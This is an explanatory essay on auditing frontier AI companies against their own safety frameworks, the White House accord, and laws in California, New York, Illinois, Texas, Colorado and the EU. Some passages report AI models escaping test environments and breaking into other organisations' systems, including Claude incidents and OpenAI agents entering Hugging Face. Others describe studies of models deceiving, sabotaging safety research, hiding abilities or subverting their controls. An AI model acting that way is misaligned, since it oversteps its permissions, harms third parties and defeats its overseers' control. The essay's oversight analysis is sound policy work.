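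The phrase "operating as intended" matters most to an auditor because it makes the company's own intentions the criterion. Suppose a company designs a monitor to alert its security staff within an hour if a model tries to reach an outside network. The auditor stages 40 attempts, and each triggers an alert within an hour, so the control is operating as intended. An AI agent might do serious damage in four minutes, but an auditor who kept strictly to the third layer would not have to report that an hour is too long.

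The first layer contains a promise that is much harder to keep, since a company that "ensures" its models do not hack anything breaks that promise with a single incident. Before the signing, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. Mascellino adds that Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. Three of the six signatories would therefore have struggled to show that they had kept this promise during the summer. The outside auditor is asked to assess the controls, not to confirm that no incidents occurred, but a sensible auditor would still request the incident list because each incident is evidence about a control.

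### Auditors first, standards later

The accord set no dates. The government's AI task force met the companies on 3 December, and the White House published deadlines that evening. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines. SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, is now listed as a signatory in place of xAI.

| What each company has to do | Due date |
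|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a dated plan for its technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent directors to check whether it is complying | 31 January 2027 |

The first four are easy to check against a calendar. The last is weaker. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House wording, which says only that the companies "will aim to" have the committee meet. A company whose committee first met in March could still say it had aimed for January. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

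The deadlines allow a company to hire its auditor on 31 December and write the standards for its controls a month later, so the auditor may sign a contract before the criteria exist. An accountant following ISAE 3000 could not accept an assurance engagement then, because the accountant must first find the criteria suitable. The company would have to hire the accountant for preparatory work or choose an evaluator whose profession has no such rule. The accord allows for an "auditor or evaluator", although the December statement mentions only an auditor.

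An auditor who starts early could read the draft standards and object to a word like "appropriate" while the company can still change it. But an auditor who helps write the standards will later be judging their own work. The phrase "minimum internal standards" also suggests that each company will write its own, in which case six auditors could each apply a different minimum and all report success.

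The government may yet narrow these differences. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period to settle how the government should deal with the technology. It also has a working group on the accord. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force's first official meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. The period ends in mid-February, about two weeks after the internal standards are due, so the working group would have a little time to compare the standards if the companies handed them over.

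Avani Desai, chief executive of the audit firm Schellman, sees a different gap in *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article for Fortune (Desai, 2026). She objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. She describes an evaluator who agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, which customers mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. She wants assessors to use defined criteria, explain their methods, disclose commercial relationships and submit to independent quality review.

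Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, as the article acknowledges, and would gain if the companies had to hire accredited firms. The text of the accord still supports her criticism, as anyone can confirm by reading the third layer. But her remedies deal mostly with the assessors. Even an accredited, independent firm would have to measure the one-hour alert against the company's intention unless somebody supplied a stricter criterion.

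### What embedded assessors measure against

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to let outside assessors work inside their companies. These embedded assessors have no common standard. Some test the company's claims about risk, while others investigate research questions they agreed on with the company.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and cited the accord as one of the reasons. When Anthropic announced a similar partnership with the consultancy Accenture a month earlier, it wrote that embedded evaluators could verify "that it is keeping its safety commitments". That announcement, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should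 report.

METR's published work so far starts from Anthropic's Risk Reports, in which the company argues that the risks from its models are acceptable. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, the section on misalignment, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions, rests on eight claims. They include claims that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that the company's analysis of possible threats is sufficient. A reviewer can take these claims one at a time, much as an auditor takes criteria, but "low" and "sufficient" are no easier to test here than in OpenAI's framework.

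Access determines how far such a review can go. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was done for METR under terms that predated the October announcement, and it relied only on the company's internal version of the report. With only the report, a reviewer can check whether the conclusion follows from the eight claims but is much less likely to find out whether the claims are true.

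METR's next review covered the risk that AI speeds up AI research too quickly for people to keep control. METR had extensive non-public data for this review and a clearer criterion, because Anthropic had set itself an early warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

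In the public version of its August report, Anthropic estimated that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that the overall speed-up might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was therefore true of the central estimate but left out Anthropic's uncertainty. An outsider with only the public version could not have known this, which is a good reason to let auditors compare a company's published statements with its internal ones.

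The case also shows that a company can cross its own threshold while the danger remains low. METR reported both the possible crossing and the low risk. Reporting only the crossing would alarm readers unnecessarily, while leaving it out would hide a possible failure of the company's own warning system.

Readers could not check much of this for themselves. Under the October terms, Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can redact them. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said this was to protect information that could help competitors. METR could still state its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but readers have to trust its judgement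 on whether the evidence supports those conclusions.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls. They will examine whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

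Those are important questions, but they have no pass mark. If Apollo Research found attempted subversion in 0.2 per cent of internal tasks, somebody would still have to decide whether that was acceptable. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes something closer to an audit. Over six weeks, Transluce staff will review the scope and quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, including how well they capture behaviour such as deception. They will judge the tests largely by Transluce's expert view of what makes a good one.

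OpenAI's pilot also illustrates how an audit's result can depend on which promise the auditor picks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, finds it plausible that the pilot meets OpenAI's commitment under the accord, as the company claims. However, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September to give outside evaluators "employee level" access, and Mowshowitz concludes that the pilot falls short of that. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) likewise describes the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman's pledge. An auditor testing OpenAI's commitments on outside evaluation would need to include both promises, since the company might prefer to be tested on the easier one.

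### Compliance reviews and public scorecards

A more systematic version of this work would use the whole framework as the criteria. Homewood and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, propose that an independent outsider assess whether a company complies with its framework. They discuss who could do the review, what information the reviewer could use, how to judge compliance, how much to publish, how the findings should affect development and deployment, and when to do the review. For each question they suggest a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive approach, so a company could start with a modest review and expand it.

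They expect such reviews to improve compliance and to reassure people inside and outside the company. They also expect costs, security risks from giving outsiders sensitive information, and damage to the company's reputation if the reviewer finds a breach. They think practices from other industries can partly address these problems. The risk to reputation is an odd objection, because a review that could never embarrass the company would not be worth much, but it does explain why a company might prefer the minimalist version.

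The proposal sets out a design but reports no trial, so it cannot show how often reviewers would find breaches. A compliance review also does not assess whether the framework is any good. For OpenAI's sentence on safeguards, the reviewer would check whether the Safety Advisory Group had met in time, and another expert would have to judge whether the safeguards were strong enough.

Outsiders can do part of such an audit without the company's cooperation. In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, on subjects such as security testing and the labelling of AI-generated content, and 16 companies eventually signed. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang and colleagues (2025) turned these commitments into a detailed rubric and scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed.

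OpenAI had the highest score, 83 per cent, while the average across all 16 companies was just over half. The companies scored worst on the promise to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could use to copy it. The average was 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The other five averaged roughly 54 per cent, so the low figure mostly reflects companies that had disclosed nothing that earned credit.

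A company could have scored zero even if it guarded its weights well but published nothing about it, perhaps because its security staff advised against giving attackers any information. The scores measure public proof that a company kept its promises, which can differ greatly from whether it kept them. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose how they meet their commitments in a form that others can verify. An auditor with access to the security logs could have determined whether each of the 11 companies guarded its weights well.

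The White House had negotiated the eight commitments with the first signatories, and later signatories accepted the same list, so the researchers could use the rubric to compare companies. Most audits of a company's promises lack this advantage. Frontier AI frameworks, for example, differ so much that a company with 95 per cent compliance may have promised far less than one with 80 per cent.

### Is a company's own promise a good criterion?

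Using the company's own commitments as the standard has several advantages. The company's framework refers to its actual teams, models and thresholds, so the auditor has less to adapt than with the NIST framework. The client also cannot easily dismiss the criteria as unfair or irrelevant, because it wrote them. A commitment can even be neutral if the company made it before it knew how its model would perform. The audit can also reveal whether the company keeps its word, which customers, staff and investors care about. The approach has precedent, since some laws now require large developers to follow their own frameworks, and the US Federal Trade Commission has for years ordered privacy assessments that rely partly on what companies wrote themselves.

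The main weakness is that the audit rewards vague promises. Suppose one company promises to block 98 per cent of requests for help with biological weapons and blocks 97 per cent, while its competitor promises "appropriate safeguards" and blocks 60 per cent. The first company fails, but the competitor can argue that it should pass. Other companies will notice, and the first company will probably include fewer numerical targets in the next edition of its framework.

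An auditor can reduce this incentive by refusing to count untestable promises as kept. Suppose a company's framework contains 40 promises, of which it kept 22, broke 3, and worded 15 too vaguely to test. The company would like to report that it kept 22 of the 25 testable promises, or 88 per cent. The auditor should print all three counts, so that readers can also see that the audit confirmed only 22 of the 40, or 55 per cent. A list of the 15 vague promises would be useful to journalists and large customers, and some companies might define their terms to get off it.

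A company also cannot fail on a subject its promises never mention. The screening company promised to test for bias but said nothing about applicants' privacy, so an audit of its promises would leave privacy out even if the tool stored every rejected CV for ten years. The auditor therefore needs a second source of criteria, and could go through an outside list, such as the NIST subcategories, and report which topics the company's promises do not cover. The company would not fail on those topics, but it would no longer appear to have passed them.

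The two sources work well together. The outside list is reasonably complete but has few thresholds, and the company's framework may supply some, though only for the topics the company chose to cover. The parties still have to agree on what to do about the gaps, so a client that chose this approach to avoid an argument over criteria may be disappointed.

### When the company rewrites the promise

A company can also change its framework, and the leading developers do so regularly. Sometimes they make a promise stricter or clearer, but they have also removed promises that an auditor could have tested.

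OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and a second in April 2025. The first tracked persuasion as one of four types of risk, along with cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The second dropped persuasion from the tracked risks. An auditor in 2024 could have checked whether OpenAI had graded a new model's ability to persuade before release, but after April 2025 skipping that step would no longer have broken a commitment in the framework.

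The 2025 version also adds an exception that lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises first to confirm that the risks have changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly and to check that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. An auditor can easily check the public acknowledgement, but OpenAI's criteria can now loosen because of a competitor's actions.

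On 14 May 2025, Anthropic replaced version 2.1 of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which dated from March, with version 2.2. In the new version, the security promise for models at the third safety level no longer covered theft of the model weights by employees who had, or could request, access to the systems that process them. Eight days later, Anthropic announced that it was applying that level's protections to a new model, Claude Opus 4. An auditor using version 2.1 might have tested whether an engineer with such access could copy the weights, but that test was outside the promise in version 2.2. The dates alone don't show whether Anthropic changed the text to fit its security or to describe an aim that it had never meant to be so broad.

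In February 2026, version 3.0 made a larger change by dropping Anthropic's unconditional promise to hold back if it did not have the required safeguards ready. Anthropic also committed to publishing regular Risk Reports. The August report lists further changes since the previous one, including new thresholds for the automation of AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic at least puts these changes near the front, where an auditor can find them.

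The companies have a reasonable defence for revising their commitments. In 2023 nobody knew which risks would appear first or how to measure them, and a framework that stayed fixed would by now direct effort to the wrong tests. A company that fears being accused of backsliding over every edit may also avoid writing anything precise. But the people who decide on a revision can see how the next model is performing, and they know which promises will soon be hard to keep. Outsiders reading the new version don't have that information.

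An auditor can protect the criteria without forbidding changes. As with the NIST framework, the auditor should name the version and keep a dated copy, then test each of the company's decisions against the version in force at the time. A promise from the company to announce any loosening 60 days before it takes effect would also help, because a last-minute loosening would then itself be a breach.

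The report should then compare the old and new versions and give the dates of both the revisions and the model tests. Suppose a company raises a threshold on 1 July, and on 20 July it tests a model that scores above the old threshold but below the new one. The company has kept its promise, but the report should give the result under each threshold and state when the company first knew the model's likely score.

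## When does a voluntary standard gain legal force?

A voluntary standard gains legal force when a law or contract attaches consequences to it. Legislators can require a company to follow its own published framework, or protect companies that follow a named standard. Regulators can punish a company that falsely claims to meet a standard, and customers can make compliance a condition of buying. EU law presumes that a product meeting certain standards meets the legal requirements they cover. These laws and contracts change the consequences of failing to meet a standard, but they seldom supply the metrics and thresholds that the standard left out.

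### Laws that bind a company to its own framework

California, New York and Illinois now legally require frontier AI frameworks, in which developers explain how they will limit severe risks. The main duties fall on a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The seller of the applicant-screening tool would be far too small to qualify.

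The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) was the first state law to require large frontier AI developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The words "comply with" let the state enforce each promise in the framework. Without them, a company could publish a framework and ignore it.

SB 53 lists ten topics that the framework must address, including the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of using a model inside the company. The company only has to describe how it "approaches" each topic, so it can set a high threshold or a low one.

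One of the topics is how the company incorporates national and international standards, and this can make the NIST AI RMF binding. A developer that writes "we carry out MEASURE 2.6 and 2.7 for every frontier model before release" has to do so, whereas one that writes "our approach is informed by NIST" gives an auditor very little to check.

SB 53 also covers only catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A promise about bias in hiring would probably fall outside the law even if a large developer put it in its framework.

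New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment to it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
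|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start on 1 January 2028 |
| Published framework | Required | Required | Required |
| Annual outside audit | Not required | Not required | Required |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
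| Who enforces it | State Attorney General | State Attorney General | State Attorney General |

SB 53 lets a company change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days. A developer could therefore raise a capability threshold in the same month that a model approaches it. But an auditor can at least check the justification. If the company wrote that "new research shows the old threshold was too cautious", the auditor can ask for the research and find out whether anyone at the company had read it before the model's test results came in.

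The company also must not make a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance with the framework, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. But nobody is required to check compliance routinely, so the Attorney General may learn of a breach only from an employee, a journalist or an incident.

### The Illinois audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require outside audits of AI models, according to DLA Piper (2026). The Senate voted for the bill 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

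A large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later. A company whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2028 would qualify at the start of 2029 and need an auditor from about April.

According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Illinois act. For each material deviation, the auditor must explain it and recommend improvements. The report must also include a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible for compliance have real authority. The auditor must describe the methodology and the information reviewed, and disclose any conflicts of interest.

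This audit covers the developer's own framework indirectly. The auditor tests compliance with the act, which requires the developer to follow its framework, so breaking the framework also breaks the act. Wilson Sonsini goes further and describes the audit as one of compliance with the act's framework requirements. A separate Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act*, would have the auditor report directly on whether a developer had complied with its own safety protocol. The audit under SB 315 is wider because it also covers duties such as reporting incidents on time.

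The act sets the scope of the audit, so a developer can't ask the auditor to leave out cybersecurity. But the developer still writes the framework, so it can get an easier audit by promising less in it.

The act also requires the auditor's work to be "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" are the rules for auditing financial statements. Those rules would help with sampling and evidence, but they don't cover how to judge whether a model's safeguards are adequate. AI auditors have no equivalent rules that the whole field accepts.

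Before the bill passed, Senator John Curran, a Republican, told a committee that he saw nothing in it to stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. Amendments then required auditors to have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier safety. Curran became one of the bill's chief co-sponsors on 27 May. TechNet, a technology industry group, still objected that private auditors would make "highly subjective determinations" without established national standards, CNHI reported.

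TechNet has a point about subjectivity, although the industry it represents would have to pay for the audits. The objection is weaker when the developer could have worded its promise precisely. If a developer doesn't want an auditor to interpret "appropriate safeguards", it can replace the phrase with a number.

Deciding on "substantial" compliance will be harder. Suppose a developer promises to have outside experts test each model for help with biological weapons before release. It releases 12 models in a year, and the experts test 11 of them (92 per cent) in time. Most auditors would accept this if the missed test was for a small update to a translation model. If it was for the most capable model of the year, the result should not count as substantial compliance, because the company skipped the test where it mattered most. The auditor and developer should agree before the year begins which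 promises are so important that a single breach rules out a favourable conclusion.

Readers will learn more from the list of deviations than from the overall verdict. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency also get redacted copies, while the developer keeps the full version as long as the model is in use and for five years afterward. An official who suspects that the redactions hide a serious deviation would have to request more information.

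SB 315 also carries penalties, unlike the White House accord. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, lists violations that can lead to a fine, including failing to have the audit done, publish a required document or report a critical incident. The list does not include an unfavourable audit report, but such a report would still give the Attorney General a written account of where the company broke the law, which is much more than California's Attorney General can expect to receive.

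Illinois may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose standards are substantially equivalent to its own, and a developer could then comply with that document instead of many of the state's rules. NIST publishes guidance documents, so one of them could in principle qualify. The AI RMF is unlikely to qualify in its present form because it does not require developers to publish a framework, report incidents or hire an auditor.

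New York may follow Illinois. A bill introduced in May 2026 would add third-party verification to the RAISE Act, and Smith Moses' *Require AI Safety Audits* (2026) lists the Assembly version as still in committee.

### An alleged breach of SB 53

California's law was about a month old when a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had broken it. The dispute was over the wording of OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework.

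In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the framework requires special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before the release.

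OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and pointed to a clarification in the safety report released with the model. According to the clarification, a model needs the extra safeguards only if it combines high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work by itself for long periods. OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in its tests and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, agreed.

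The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked this autonomy, since a less advanced predecessor already led the rankings for completing tasks unaided. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test and relied on substitutes for one. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, found the same documents unambiguous. The Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating.

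To settle this, an auditor would need to look beyond the framework, and older internal documents would be more useful evidence. If staff had written months before the release that the safeguards applied only to highly autonomous models, OpenAI's reading would look sincere. If the condition first appeared in the week of the release, it would look like a new criterion that the company adopted because the model could not meet the old one. The auditor would also have to judge the substitute tests, because under OpenAI's reading the result depends on them.

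The timing matters whichever side is right. OpenAI clarified the framework in a document released with the product, so nobody outside the company could object to the interpretation before the model was in use. A company that finds its own wording ambiguous should correct the framework before releasing the model.

Before SB 53 applied, a company that broke its own published safety policy faced little beyond bad publicity. Drew reported in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* that xAI published a safety policy in August 2025 and then violated it by releasing a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1. In 2026, the same conduct could have led to a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That is a minor sum for companies of this size, and a public finding by the state would probably hurt them more.

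SB 53's weakness is that it accepts almost any framework. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Fortune that the law asks companies to adopt a voluntary plan of their choice and be honest about it. His group's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* makes the wider criticism that companies grade their own work and also write the standards for it, which the group considers largely inadequate. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, after lobbying against it the year before. One expert told Fortune (2026) that tougher rules might help OpenAI keep its lead by making things harder for competitors.

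### Safe harbours that name the NIST framework

A safe harbour protects a company from liability if the company follows a named standard. The company can ignore the standard, but it then loses that defence.

Colorado's original AI Act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), required companies using high-risk AI, including tools for employment decisions, to have a reasonable programme for managing risk. The NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 were among the standards for judging whether a programme was reasonable. The act also gave companies a defence if the Attorney General sued. To use it, a company had to discover the violation through users' feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, correct it, and show that it was "otherwise in compliance with" the latest version of the NIST framework or a comparable one.

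An auditor supporting that defence would have had trouble applying the word "compliance", since NIST lets each organisation choose which outcomes to pursue. The phrase "latest version" is also a problem, because it lets NIST change what the defence requires without a vote in the state. If NIST deletes a subcategory, a company no longer needs it for the defence, even if legislators meant to require it.

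Colorado replaced the act in 2026, so the old defence may no longer apply. Anyone who commissioned an audit to support it should have a lawyer compare the new text with the old before paying for another audit.

The Texas Attorney General enforces the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which has been in force since 1 January 2026. Under the Act, a defendant escapes liability if it discovers its own violation through an internal review process and "substantially complies with the most recent version" of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework for managing AI risk. The Profile fits a chatbot much better than a tool that only scores applicants, so the seller of the screening tool would probably point to another recognised framework, either the AI RMF itself or ISO/IEC 42001.

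But the seller may not need the defence. The Texas law prohibits companies from developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and unequal results alone do not prove intent. A selection-rate ratio of 0.75 would therefore not establish a violation, though a manager's email asking engineers to keep the ratio low might.

The Texas act doesn't state how much compliance is substantial. Counting completed actions won't settle this, because each organisation chooses among the Profile's more than 200 actions. Suppose a company selects 60 actions as relevant to its chatbot and carries out 54. It has done 90 per cent of what it selected but less than 27 per cent of what NIST suggested. A company that selected only ten easy actions and completed them all would have done 100 per cent of what it selected.

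A better test starts from the risks. The auditor could ask which of the Profile's 12 risks affect the product, whether the company had a working response to each, and whether it had a good reason for every action it left out. An omission connected to the violation deserves the most attention. If the chatbot gave users instructions for self-harm and the company had skipped all the actions on testing for dangerous content, completing 54 actions on other subjects should not excuse it.

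Only a court can decide whether the company qualifies for the defence. The auditor should therefore report what the company did and leave the legal conclusion to lawyers. If the report does say that the company "substantially complies", it should at least state that the parties defined the term themselves, and they should have done so before the violation.

Safe harbours give companies a reason to adopt a standard they might otherwise ignore, and both states reward a company for finding its own mistakes. Safe harbours work less well with a standard as flexible as NIST's, because a company may do only the minimum that looks respectable on paper. A state could reduce this problem by naming the subcategories a company must satisfy, but it would then have to keep the list up to date.

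### Rules about who may audit

Some legislators have focused on the auditors rather than the criteria. The 2025 drafts of California's AB 1405 centred on a public register that AI auditors would have to join before doing audits required by state law, with a way for people to report misconduct. An employer could use such a register to check that an auditor is registered and has no record of complaints, but not to find out whether the auditor requires a ratio of 0.80 or only a documented evaluation.

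The 2025 drafts of SB 813, another California bill, were more ambitious. The state would approve private organisations to certify developers under plans that the state had reviewed. Each organisation would propose its own criteria, so if the state approved more than one, a developer could compare their plans and apply to the most lenient. The early drafts also gave certified developers some protection in lawsuits over injuries, which would have made a lenient certifier even more attractive.

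Virginia's HB 797 deals with similar bodies, usually called independent verification organisations. According to DLA Piper, the state's SB 384 orders a study of whether the idea is feasible, and a federal draft, the Great American AI Act, would license such organisations nationally.

Barmann (2026) reported in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* that Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI bill by mid-November, even though OpenAI and Anthropic supported one. An auditor therefore cannot use the federal bill as a legal standard. Its progress still matters to anyone planning for the Illinois audits, because a federal law could override state rules. SB 53, for example, does not apply where federal law preempts it.

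Licensing can remove incompetent auditors and give others a reason to fear losing their licence, which is valuable when a report depends on judgement. But two competent, licensed auditors can still reach opposite conclusions about the same AI system if one applies a stricter threshold. To prevent that, the licensing body would have to review the thresholds as well as the auditors.

### False claims and contracts

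A company that claims to follow a voluntary standard can become liable if the claim is deceptive. US federal law prohibits deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the ban. California and other states have similar laws.

The FTC has used this power against companies that falsely claimed to take part in Privacy Shield, a voluntary arrangement for transferring personal data from Europe. In December 2024 it used the same power against IntelliVision, a seller of facial recognition software, which it accused of advertising its product as free of racial and gender bias without adequate evidence. The company settled and agreed not to make such claims without competent and reliable testing.

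Suppose the screening company advertises that its tool "meets the NIST AI Risk Management Framework", but it applied only 15 of the 72 subcategories and skipped those on bias. The company might call the claim literally true, since NIST allows such a selection, but an employer would probably understand it to mean that somebody had checked the tool for discrimination. An auditor should test the claim against that ordinary meaning, because the legal test for deception is how a reasonable customer would understand the words. "We applied 15 of NIST's 72 subcategories, listed here" would be a safer advertisement.

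California has used this kind of law against OpenAI, whose agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. The state sued on 16 November 2026 under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* does not list SB 53 among the statutes on its first page. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments under constant monitoring, while failing to follow its own internal policies.

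These allegations go beyond what SB 53 makes binding, since that law covers a published framework and statements about catastrophic risk. Unfair competition law can also apply to a blog post or a line in a product announcement. Because of the lawsuit, an auditor testing a company's commitments has reason to collect more than the official framework. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and said the company takes misalignment seriously. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

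Deception law discourages companies from making specific promises, as does any audit of a company against its own promises. A company can be sued for falsely claiming "constant monitoring" but can hardly be sued for saying "we care deeply about safety". Legislators who want specific promises have to require them, as SB 53 does at least for the list of topics.

Contracts avoid some of this because the buyer can demand precise terms. If an employer's contract with the screening company requires a ratio of at least 0.80 every quarter, the employer can enforce it by withholding payment, ending the contract or suing for damages. The auditor then tests the tool against the contract and doesn't have to judge whether 0.80 is the right figure. A clause requiring the seller to "align with the NIST AI RMF" is much harder to enforce because the parties would have to argue later about what "align" meant.

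Government contracts can make a standard binding and expose suppliers to further penalties. American defence contracts require contractors to meet a NIST cybersecurity standard, SP 800-171, and to report a score to the government. In March 2025 the US Department of Justice announced that the contractor MORSECORP would pay $4.6 million to settle allegations about its cybersecurity. The company had reported a score of 104, close to the maximum of 110. An outside consultant later put the score at minus 142, and the company took almost a year to correct the score it had reported.

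The government could show the discrepancy because SP 800-171 has definite requirements and a scoring method. A contractor's false claim to follow the AI RMF would be much harder to prove. A government department that wants to use the AI RMF in contracts should first write out the criteria it expects suppliers to meet.

### Harmonised standards and the EU code of practice

The EU gives certain standards a more formal role. At the European Commission's request, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write harmonised standards for the AI Act. Once the Commission publishes a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a high-risk AI system that meets the standard has a presumption of conformity. This means national authorities presume that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they can show that it does not.

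The presumption covers only the legal requirements that the standard covers. If the screening company met a harmonised standard on quality management, authorities would presume that its quality management was lawful, but not that its training data represented women well enough, because that is a separate requirement. An auditor should therefore match each legal requirement with the clause that covers it, and use other means to test any requirement that no clause covers.

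An amendment to the EU AI Act, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment until 2 December 2027. AI that forms part of products already under EU safety law, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028. The delay gives the standards bodies more time to finish their work, but a company that waits for every standard may have little time to redesign its product. If the standards are late or inadequate, the Commission can write common specifications with the same legal effect.

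Sellers of most recruitment tools assess for themselves whether the product conforms, without an outside body. An independent audit can still help them persuade customers or find mistakes before the authorities do. A seller that gets the assessment wrong can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for most breaches of the high-risk duties.

General-purpose models, which can perform many tasks, have their own rules and a code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. The rules have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Companies that put a model on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to make it comply.

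Developers can choose whether to sign the code. Those that do may use it to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available, but it doesn't give them the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would. Developers that don't sign have to show compliance in some other way.

An auditor working with the code can test definite commitments, such as keeping technical documentation and reporting serious incidents. Under the safety chapter, though, each developer of the most capable models writes its own framework and defines which risks it considers acceptable, so the EU's approach is much like California's. The Commission can at least question those definitions when it assesses compliance, whereas SB 53 gives California no explicit power to reject a weak framework.

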